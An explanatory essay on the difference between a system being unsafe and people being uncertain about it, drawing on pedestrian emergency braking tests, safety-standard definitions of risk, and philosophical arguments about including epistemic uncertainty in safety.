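# Safety and Uncertainty in Requirements for AI Systems

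## What is the difference between being unsafe and being uncertain?

In engineering, a system is safe when the harm it may cause stays within a limit that people accept. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which may include not knowing whether a system stays within that limit. The two often come up together in work on artificial intelligence. A programmer who writes ordinary software sets down what the program should do, and a colleague can check it line by line. As *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains, developers who use machine learning mostly give up that written specification and instead collect examples, from which a training procedure produces the program, or model. Nobody can tell by reading the model what it will do with a picture unlike any of the examples. The people who have to make such a system safe therefore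 spend much of their time on what they do not know, and they can easily mistake that uncertainty for danger.

### The emergency brake

A car's automatic emergency brake for pedestrians uses a camera to film the road ahead and a learned detector to find people in each picture, and it brakes if the car is about to hit one of them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a brake of this kind that runs in a simulator and was published with its code. Its detector, from the widely used YOLO family, splits each picture into a grid, draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score. Cars on the road also have such brakes. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, issued a standard that covers them. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new light vehicles must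 detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and must brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph.

For this brake, harm mainly means the injury or death of a pedestrian. It also includes injuries to people when a vehicle stops for no reason and is hit from behind. American truckers have complained of brakes that activated at the shadow of an overpass, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a person the detector has missed. A hazard may not cause harm, because the driver may brake or the person may jump out of the way.

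Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, usually by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-hundred chance of one death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths are therefore the same risk, 0.01 expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to an American reactor safety study of 1975 and lists four other common meanings of the word, which may explain many misunderstandings about risk. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context. It is rarely zero, because a brake that reacted to the slightest sign of a person, for example, would also keep stopping for shadows.

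A safety requirement is a testable condition that a system must meet so that a named hazard stays within tolerable risk. Paterson and colleagues derive one for a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs, where the hazard is a missed sign. They suggest basing the tolerable number of misses per thousand miles on a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs a car meets in a thousand miles gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. They then account for the many pictures the camera takes of each sign and the room the car needs to stop. The resulting requirement applies to the detector alone, which must find the sign, in its correct place, in 95% of the pictures from within 80 metres. A second requirement keeps false sightings below 1% per picture, because stopping for no reason is also dangerous. The same steps, applied to pedestrians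 instead of stop signs, lead to a requirement for the brake.

### A property of the car and a property of somebody's knowledge

Whether the brake is safe depends on the brake and on where people use it, not on what anyone knows about it. Paterson and colleagues insist that nobody can claim a learned component is safe except as part of some system, in some environment, with its particular hazards. The same detector might be safe in a slow car-park shuttle and unsafe at 45 mph on an unlit road. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed to work in its operational design domain.

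Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in someone's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous. She is uncertain about being poisoned, but she runs no risk of it because grass snakes have no poison. On this account, risk in everyday speech relates to uncertainty roughly as truth relates to belief. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the University of York, likewise has separate entries for "the degree of freedom from hazard risk" and "justified confidence in safety".

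*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a real test of automatic braking by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The IIHS drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph along a dark or dimly lit track towards a crossing dummy. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much as roadworkers do. Yet the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the IIHS's own night-time evaluation, for which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the motoring organisation AAA also found uneven results at night, with high-visibility clothing sometimes improving avoidance and sometimes leading to a complete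 loss of detection.

The IIHS percentages come from deliberately hard conditions and don't show how well cars perform in ordinary driving. The CR-V had the same trouble with reflective strips before the test as after it, so the researchers changed what people knew about the car without changing the car itself.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains in a process, as someone has modelled it, however much they learn about it. For example, a car may stop a few centimetres further on when the same brake test is repeated with the same dummy, and a child at the kerb may or may not step out. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge that more learning could in principle reduce. *Safe AI* (2022) describes it as the ignorance of an actor, so it always belongs to somebody. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome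 for a given picture would have no epistemic uncertainty about that picture, even though several outcomes would still be possible.

The line between chance and missing knowledge can move, though. A coin toss looks like pure chance until someone measures the coin's physical state closely enough to predict the result better than a guess would, which shows that some of the apparent chance was missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin to argue that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model of the situation. The same applies to the brake. An ordinary camera may not be able to distinguish a person from a post in a dark shape, but the engineers may resolve that uncertainty by adding a camera that senses heat.

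Machine-learning researchers usually mean something narrower by epistemic uncertainty, namely doubt about a model's internal parameters after training, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes. A popular formula measures it with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the prediction is fifty-fifty and 0 when it is certain. Train several versions of the detector on the same task, then compute:

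epistemic part = entropy of the average prediction − average of the separate entropies

Suppose two versions process a picture of a shape in the road. If both give a 50% chance that it is a person, the total is 1 bit and the average of the separate entropies is also 1 bit, so the difference is zero and the formula counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. If one version gives 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each version has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits for the epistemic part. If both versions give 2%, the total falls to 0.14 bits and the epistemic part is zero, even when the shape is a person.

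*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises this formula at length. With limited data, the formula only estimates how much the uncertainty would shrink with more data, and the estimate can be badly wrong. A model's uncertainty about its own predictions also doesn't show how well those predictions match reality, which is the problem with the two versions that agree on 2%. The paper's broader complaint is that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. That seems right, and it is a reason to check what any number labelled "uncertainty" measures.

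### Whose uncertainty?

It is also worth asking whose it is. With the brake there are at least three candidates: the model, the engineer and the regulator.

The detector computes a score for each picture. Engineers use this score as an uncertainty estimate, a number meant to indicate how likely the output for that picture is to be wrong. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) warns that the probabilities a model attaches to its predictions may not match its actual chance of being correct.

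The engineer is uncertain about the detector. She wants to know how often it will miss people on real roads, but she only has a failure rate from a set of test pictures. The same paper calls the difference between the two an "assurance gap". For example, suppose the detector misses 5% of people in the dark and 0.1% by day. If one test scene in ten is dark, she measures an overall miss rate of 0.59%. If three in ten encounters on the road happen in the dark, the actual rate is 1.57%, more than two and a half times as high, and she couldn't tell this from the overall test figure alone.

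The regulator is uncertain about whole cars from many manufacturers. In a November 2026 notice quoted by Land Line, NHTSA wrote that "there is uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" with the braking standard on time. The agency proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light.

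These uncertainties can be completely different for the same case. An engineer who has watched a car hit the dummy in reflective strips in ten out of ten tests has little doubt about what the car will do in that case. The detector's scores on the same pictures might indicate high or low confidence. A regulator who has seen only daylight results knows nothing about how the car responds to the dummy in reflective strips.

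### Safe or unsafe, known or unknown

A system's safety and people's knowledge of it can vary separately, so they can combine in four ways. The car industry uses a grid of this kind in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a standard for hazards that can arise even when no part has failed. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe or unsafe and known or unknown. The same grid also works for things simpler than traffic.

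| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A box that someone has opened and found empty. *Brake:* the Forester at 25 mph with a dummy in black, where it stopped short in every IIHS run. | An uninspected box that happens to be empty. *Brake:* one that would stop in time for a person pushing a pram, though nobody has tried it. |
| **Unsafe** | Russian roulette with one round in six chambers. *Brake:* the CR-V and a dummy in reflective strips, after the test. | An uninspected box with a live shell inside. *Brake:* the same CR-V and the same strips, before the test. |

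Russian roulette is unsafe even though its risk is known exactly. The chance of death is one in six, about 17%, and knowing this does not lower it. An uninspected box that happens to be empty is harmless, but the police might reasonably clear the building because they don't know what is inside.

Once the cylinder has stopped spinning, the chamber under the hammer is either loaded or empty, just as the box is. We call pulling the trigger on an empty chamber unsafe, but opening an empty box safe, because we count different things as the system. In roulette, the system is the whole procedure of spinning the cylinder and pulling the trigger with a live round somewhere in the gun. In the other case, it is a single box with nothing in it. If someone had picked that box blindly from six, one of which held a bomb, then picking and opening it would have carried the same one-in-six risk as the revolver,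 whatever this particular box contained. Safety requirements for cars apply to procedures in this sense. They cover a type of brake over all the trips its owners make, so one trip that ended well is very little evidence that the brake is safe.

Whether the brake is "known" to be "unsafe" also depends on who knows and what the brake is required to do. Honda's engineers may have known about the problem long before IIHS did, in which case the car belonged in one column for them and in the other for its buyers. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% in general but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. The CR-V might therefore meet a requirement that the brake leave pedestrians no worse off, but it could not meet a requirement that the brake stop for a roadworker at night.

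Choosing a different limit, or changing the car or its operating conditions, can therefore move the car from one row to the other, but finding something out cannot. Borg and colleagues explain that under the ISO standard, engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know, then look for ones they don't. A scenario they find moves from unknown to known, but if its risk is too high to accept, they still have to modify the function.

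### Chance and luck

Safety still involves uncertainty in one sense, because risk includes a probability, so where there is risk, some outcome is still open. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) goes further and includes epistemic uncertainty in the definition of safety. But a probability of harm is different from doubt about that probability. "The brake misses one pedestrian in a thousand at night" is a claim about how often harm threatens. "It misses somewhere between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred" adds doubt about the rate. If the tolerable limit is one in a thousand, someone who knows only that range does not know whether the brake is safe.

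Being unsafe is easiest to separate from being uncertain with fair dice and coins, where the odds are not in dispute. For a new type of detector, every probability is an estimate, but the estimate is still distinct from how much it would change with more evidence. This distinction remains even if, as some people reasonably argue, all probabilities are degrees of belief and "one in a thousand" describes somebody's state of mind.

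A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Someone playing Russian roulette who spins the cylinder before each pull has a 58% chance of surviving three rounds, so a player will probably survive three rounds even though the game is unsafe. Similarly, a CR-V owner could drive for years without meeting a roadworker on an unlit road. Even careful testing may not prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that before airbags were put into cars in large numbers, around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many builds, including infants and pregnant women, and the airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor. Conversely, a single crash would not show that a car's brake exceeds the tolerable risk. If that risk is above zero and enough people drive the car, it may well hit someone eventually even if the brake is within the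 limit.

Whoever writes a requirement must decide whether it limits risk or uncertainty, because engineers reduce them in different ways. They reduce risk by changing a car's brake, for example, or the conditions in which it operates, and they reduce uncertainty by testing and measuring. If a requirement only asks for a confident detector, a car that hits roadworkers can still meet it. A safe car can fail a requirement for certainty because nobody has tested it yet.

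## How do safety standards define safety?

Most safety standards define safety by setting a limit on risk, and they use similar words. Many took their wording from Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC write for the committees that draft their other standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The 1999 edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk". The new word changed little, because the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Braun, Brettin and colleagues still prefer "tolerable" in *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), because it is easy to confuse an acceptable risk with one the public has actually accepted.

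The table below compares nine definitions of safety. Those for road vehicles, medical devices and the American military come from *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Braun and colleagues quote the definition in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions. The definition from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, appears in slides by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency. Two come from Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, one for control technology (*safety*, 2013) and one for electrical energy storage (*safety*, 2023). A limit is relative if the definition allows some risk and absolute if it allows none. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to traffic law.

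| Standard | Safety | What counts as harm | Limit | Where knowledge enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 (2014) | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Damage to health, property or the environment | Relative | A separate clause ties "safe" to "recognized hazards" |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | Much as in Guide 51 | Relative | Not in the definition |
| IEC vocabulary, control (2013) | "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside" | Harm to persons and goods | Relative | Not in the definition |
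| IEC vocabulary, energy storage (2023) | "freedom from risk that is not tolerable" | Harm to persons and goods | Relative, set case by case | Not in the definition |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles (2018) | "absence of unreasonable risk" | Physical injury to people | Relative | Severity is an "estimate" |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles (2022) | The same, for hazards that arise without a fault | Physical injury to people | Relative | Engineers must also look for unknown scenarios |
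| ISO 14971, medical devices (2019) | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | As in Guide 51 | Relative | Covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" |
| ICAO Doc 9859, aviation (4th edition, 2018) | Risks "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level" | Aircraft accidents and incidents | Relative | Probability is "predicted" |
| MIL-STD-882E, US military (2012, amended 2023) | "freedom from conditions that can cause" harm | Death, injury, illness, damage to equipment, property or the environment | Absolute | Not in the definition |

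Because the standards define harm differently, the same event can count as harm under one but not another. If a driverless car runs into an empty shop, the damage to the shop is harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 26262. If a control unit burns out inside its casing, nothing has reached "the outside", so the unit may still count as safe under the 2013 vocabulary entry.

Unlike Varshney's definition, none of the nine includes epistemic uncertainty. The standards take account of knowledge in other ways, the oddest of which is in Guide 51. In a clause on how to use the word "safe", ISO/IEC explain that it means "being protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", which differs from the guide's formal definition. Under this second definition, the Honda CR-V's trouble with reflective strips would not have made the car unsafe until somebody noticed it.

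The clause is probably a warning that the word "safe" is misleading, since the public tends to think it means protected from everything. ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and Koopman and Widen would replace "safe" with "has acceptable safety". ICAO's "predicted" probability needs similar care, because an airline whose forecast is wrong can record a low risk while its aircraft are dangerous.

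### Who decides what is tolerable?

When a standard defines safety in terms of tolerable risk, someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can't test a brake directly against social values or moral concepts. Braun and colleagues call this a translation gap, and they warn that the criteria engineers end up with may be unclear, incomplete, or unsuited to the kind of risk they are estimating.

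Even a simple scoring scheme doesn't settle which risks are tolerable. The Swedish slides grade probability and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply them, so a frequent minor harm and a rare disaster both score 3. Somebody still has to decide whether a 3 is tolerable in each case. ISO/IEC suggest setting the limit of tolerable risk by weighing the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, including at what cost. They also want the limit reviewed when better technology becomes affordable, so a machine that was within the limit when new may later exceed it without having changed.

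Some standards let a particular person or group decide how much risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the text of MIL-STD-882E, defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe enough) sets the acceptable level. Both standards make clear who decides, but the deciders are often not in danger themselves, as Braun and colleagues point out about weapons stationed among civilians.

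Regulators of automated driving mostly judge safety by comparison with a competent and careful human driver. Nolte and colleagues found that neither UN Regulation 157 nor the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 defines safety or risk, but that both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 likewise requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

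A limit based on human drivers is less definite than it sounds. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, 2024), Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with the statistical average driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow, or drunk. Road type alone makes a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so the choice of baseline can change the limit several-fold. It is also unclear how much safer than the baseline a machine should be. Koopman and Widen cite one study that supports deploying cars once they are 10% better than people, and another which found that being four or five times as safe might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

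A third approach is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The British defence standard Def Stan 00-56 relies on this rule. Koopman and Widen suspect that for new technology ALARP may be too strict, too lax, or both. It can require further work on a risk that is already tolerable, and it can permit a machine that nobody knows how to make tolerable, because its makers have done everything practicable.

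Testers need a numerical target to test against. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives the example of safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a protective function must be. At the strictest level, SIL 4, the function may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. If a plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year, a shutdown at the weaker end of that range fails on average once in 10,000 years.

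### Safety with no risk at all

MIL-STD-882E's definition of safety includes "freedom from conditions that can cause death" and sets no limit for acceptable risk. Read literally, it rules out every lorry, ladder and missile. The American military doesn't read it literally, and its engineers work to the standard's separate definition of *system safety*, the engineering work. The aim of that work is "to achieve acceptable risk" within constraints that include time and cost, as quoted in *System Safety* by Fairley, Pyster and Squires.

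In practice, safety standards need to define safety as a tolerable level of risk above zero, because no test can show that a system will never fail. If the tolerable number of missed stop signs is zero, a detector fails at its first miss, and no amount of successful driving can prove that it will never miss one. If the standard sets no number at all, a tester can measure the miss rate and still not know whether to approve the car.

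Nolte and colleagues found both kinds of definition in the German regulation on approving driverless vehicles. One paragraph requires that the vehicles' operation not endanger life and limb, and another requires authorities to withdraw a permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Elsewhere, the regulation permits danger up to the general risk of local traffic, and an annex requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. Nolte and colleagues argue that the strict paragraphs, taken literally, prohibit driverless vehicles altogether. Authorities would also have to withdraw a permit if they knew too little to rule a hazard out, even if the actual risk were tiny.

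The best-known defender of an absolute definition is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses. Under her definition, an injury always counts against safety, no matter who agreed to it beforehand, so a company can't make its product "safe" by persuading somebody to tolerate more injuries, as it could under a relative definition. Her definition also doesn't depend on estimates of a hazard's probability, which for new software may be little better than guesses, and it gives engineers a reason to remove a hazard even when its estimated probability is already low.

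The main objection to Leveson's definition of safety as freedom from accidents is that no working system meets it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) reports far-reaching agreement among engineers of automated vehicles on "absence of unreasonable risk", and warns against letting the public expect zero risk. Nolte and colleagues add that a car cautious enough to approach zero risk would lose much of its usefulness as transport. And if freedom from accidents means only that none have happened, then someone who survived Russian roulette was safe. Leveson's wording makes sense as an aim for designers, but before a particular machine is approved, somebody still has to decide how far short of that aim it may fall.

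### Risk as an effect of uncertainty

ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in organisations of any kind, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Nolte and colleagues call this the most general definition. They derive the engineers' definition in Guide 51 from it by expressing the uncertainty as a probability and taking the effect on objectives to be harm of a certain severity. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

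The general version is easy to misread. In everyday English, uncertainty means not knowing enough, so an "effect of uncertainty" sounds like something that goes away once people find out more. But a risk can remain even when its probability is well known. Suppose long experience with one hospital infusion pump has shown that it gives one patient in a hundred an overdose, while the rate for a new pump is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. If the overdoses are equally severe, the first pump is at least ten times as risky, though someone who equates risk with ignorance would worry about the second.

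ISO 31000's definition of risk covers chance as well as missing knowledge, so the reading above is mistaken. Even with the first pump, nobody knows which patient will get the overdose, and that uncertainty affects the hospital's objective of not hurting anyone. But the word "uncertainty" doesn't distinguish between chance and missing knowledge. A company's board may not mind, since either can upset a budget or a launch date, but the narrower definition is better for a safety requirement.

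Some drafters have tried to combine the two definitions of risk. Koopman and Widen quote a 2023 survey of functional safety terms that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, resulting from the likelihood and effect of unwanted behaviour. Anyone calculating a risk can use the likelihood and effect of the behaviour and ignore the part about uncertainty and objectives.

### Limits on more than the total

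Koopman and Widen instead criticize the standard definitions because a total can hide too much. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Often a car had stopped because it couldn't handle the situation, which is cautious but bad if the car blocks a fire engine. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents hurt a person, so they barely count under a definition limited to physical injury. Eleven of the 74 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

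Koopman and Widen also imagine an automated fleet that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In a made-up example, 100 people die each year without the fleet, 20 of them pedestrians. With the fleet, 50 die, 40 of them pedestrians, so total risk is halved even though pedestrians are twice as likely to be killed.

They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a good safety feature hides the harm done by something else. Suppose all automated cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. The automated cars may then have fewer deaths than average even if switching on the computer driver makes each of them more dangerous. They cite an analysis in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although the cars were still said to be much safer than the average American car.

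Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on some other aspect of the system. One constraint will usually be the familiar limit on total risk. Others might cap the risk to pedestrians, forbid rolling through stop signs even if doing so reduced crashes, or require a car to leave the lane when a fire engine approaches. Koopman and Widen also replace harm with the broader "loss", which includes dead animals and "negative societal externalities". They define risk as the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how important the consequences are to stakeholders. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) adopts the idea and extends it to any complex system, autonomous or not.

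Nolte and colleagues object that existing definitions of risk already leave room for more than physical harm, and that "loss" mostly moves the difficulty into a new term. They would keep the old formula and broaden harm to include violations of things people value, such as mobility or obedience to the law. Koopman and Widen answer this kind of proposal by arguing that a company that wants to comply cheaply will read an old definition as narrowly as it can, so a standard should state what it means. They seem right about this, at least for companies of that kind.

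It is harder to decide what to do when constraints conflict, for example when the only way to clear a path for a fire engine is to drive onto a closed road. A single total has faults, but it gives engineers a way to choose. Somebody also has to decide which stakeholders and which of their demands to include in a list of constraints.

Koopman and Widen's scheme also makes acceptability depend on knowledge. A system is acceptable if it meets all its constraints "as shown by a safety case", so a car that meets every constraint is not acceptable if its makers have not yet shown this. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to allow on the road, but as a description of the car it does not separate how dangerous the car is from how much anyone has proved about it.

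### What AI adds

Standards bodies have so far fitted AI into their existing families of standards. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, lists two examples from 2024: ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI systems, and ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and AI in road vehicles. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series continues the work of TR 5469. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the main functional safety standards in these two areas, both define safety by a relative limit on risk.

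The definition of a hazard is harder to apply to learned software. In ISO 26262, hazards come from malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. For a detector trained on examples, much of that intention was never written down, so it can be hard to say whether failing to detect a person wearing reflective strips is a malfunction. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by counting incomplete specifications and technical limitations as causes of hazards. Adelard finds that the missing specification makes hazards very difficult to analyse, and recommends looking at the whole system around the AI before the AI component itself.

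Other documents focus on how to argue that a system is safe. McGeorge and Glomsrud cite DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, in which assurance means building an argument from claims and evidence. Such an argument can raise confidence that a system is safe, but the limit on risk must come from another source.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have published their own safety frameworks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticises these frameworks for replacing claims about safety with claims about "capabilities risks" and for failing to justify their targets. The criticism has some merit. For example, a developer might set a threshold at a model's ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. To turn this into a limit on harm, somebody would have to estimate how often such attacks would happen and how much damage they would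 do, and then decide how much damage people should tolerate.

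## Should uncertainty be part of the definition of safety?

Safety standards mostly define safety as a low enough risk and leave epistemic uncertainty out. The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argue in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that this is a mistake. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, summarise their definition as the reduction or minimisation of risk and epistemic uncertainty about outcomes severe enough to be harmful.

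*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains that, in decision theory, people decide under "risk" when they know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and under "uncertainty" when they don't, as when choosing between two dinner parties. Strictly speaking, only dice, coins and roulette wheels count as "risk" in this sense, so engineers nearly always work under uncertainty. Defining safety only as low calculated risk would leave out every danger that nobody can calculate.

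People don't agree on what "safety" means, so asking them doesn't settle whether uncertainty should be part of the definition. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) asked 518 people in North American industry, about half of them safety professionals, and found no agreed definition. The respondents' most common words were "risk", "hazard", "protect", "harm" and "control". A table of earlier definitions in the same paper credits Möller, Hansson and Peterson with the view that safety is a state of low risk, which they had set out to improve on. AI researchers don't agree either. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records definitions ranging from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen".

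### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson bases his case on four principles of safe design that engineers already follow. Engineers remove a hazard instead of containing it, for example by choosing a fireproof material over a flammable one that they would have to keep cool. They add safety factors, so that a bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load it will meet. They build in negative feedback that shuts a system down when something goes wrong, like the dead man's handle that stops a train if the driver falls asleep. And they arrange several independent barriers in a row, so that if one fails the next still holds.

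Hansson argues that engineers often can't justify these measures by how much each reduces the probability of harm, as they could if safety meant only low calculated risk. Engineers use safety factors to allow for heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. They can in principle assign probabilities to loads and material strengths, but even there they have too little data on extreme values. Two curves may fit the same strength tests equally well yet give very different probabilities for a very weak beam. It is even less clear how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

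Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in a copper canister, surround the canister with clay and bury both in deep rock. Hansson writes that the whole series of barriers would not be necessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis. The clay and the rock are there in case the copper fails for a reason that nobody included in the calculations.

Hansson's best example is about lifeboats. The Titanic could float with four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded, so its owners thought it unsinkable and carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson then imagines a new ship with a convincing plan and an extremely low calculated probability of sinking. Lifeboats for it would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and the money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation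 may be wrong.

Most people would probably agree about the lifeboats, but it is less clear what follows for the definition of safety. Someone who defines safety as low risk can also justify fitting them, because the actual risk may be much higher than the calculated one. Hansson explicitly targets risk as probabilistic risk analysts calculate it, and his argument succeeds against that notion of risk. But most standards limit risk without requiring that it be judged by calculation.

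In his thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006), Möller makes the stronger claim that defining safety as only the reduction of risk cannot fully account for several of these engineering principles. His later thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice*, lists 24 such principles and uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain them.

### Safe in whose judgement?

Besides distinguishing absolute from relative safety, the three philosophers distinguish objective from subjective safety. A footbridge is subjectively safe for a walker who believes it will hold. It is objectively safe if the danger really is small enough, whatever anyone believes. The two distinctions are independent. If a walker is sure that a rotten bridge cannot collapse, the bridge is absolutely safe in the subjective sense, but it is not even relatively safe in the objective sense.

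Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues that a strictly objective concept of safety cannot be achieved, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate and so involves some epistemic uncertainty. He proposes an "intersubjective" concept instead, in which safety depends, roughly, on the best judgement a community can reach. This is more objective than one person's feelings, though still not a fact independent of everybody.

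"There is no objective safety" does not seem to follow from "every evaluation is an estimate." Every measurement of a bridge's length is also an estimate, but the bridge still has a length. A defender of Möller could reply that a probability of collapse, unlike a length, depends on how someone classifies the bridge. The bridge will either collapse this year or not, and a figure such as one in a million depends on which other bridges it is grouped with. This is a real difficulty, but it affects any definition of safety that mentions probability, including Möller's.

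Experts often call the public irrational for refusing a risk that the experts estimate to be small. This criticism assumes that the public should follow the experts whenever the experts know more. Möller rejects that assumption in his 2006 thesis, because experts can know more than everyone else and still not know enough.

### What expected loss leaves out

Varshney brought the philosophers' definition into machine learning by comparing it with the quantity that training procedures try to make small. That quantity is the expected loss, which machine-learning researchers also call risk:

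R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here h is the model, x is an input, y is the correct answer for it, and L is the loss, a number for how wrong the model's output is. The function f gives how often each combination of input and answer turns up. To compute R(h), take the loss for every possible combination, weight it by how often that combination occurs, and add everything up. Since nobody knows f, developers use the average loss over m examples instead:

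R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

A model that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous might have a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If it gets 100 of 10,000 photographs wrong, its average loss is 0.01. With enough examples drawn from the same source as the model's future patients, this average comes close to R(h). Varshney explains why that can still not be enough for safety.

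The future patients may come from a different source, such as a clinic with other cameras or other kinds of patients. That clinic has a different f, so the figure of 0.01 may not apply there. Sometimes developers cannot find out what the new f is, so they cannot correct for the shift.

Even without a shift, some inputs may be so rare that the training examples include none. If no training photograph shows a certain rare cancer, the model's answer for it comes entirely from inductive bias, the built-in tendencies of that type of model.

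A model may also be used only a few times, in which case a low average error rate over millions of cases offers little reassurance to the people affected. If the true error rate is 1% and a doctor uses the model on 20 patients, there is an 18% chance of at least one error, and a single error makes the rate among those patients 5%.

Finally, the loss may not measure anything that matters to people. If every error has the same loss, a model with 100 false alarms and no missed cancers has twice the expected loss of a model with no false alarms and 50 missed cancers. Developers can give a missed cancer a larger loss, but the harm may also depend on the patient, and a loss computed only from the prediction and the right answer cannot account for differences between patients.

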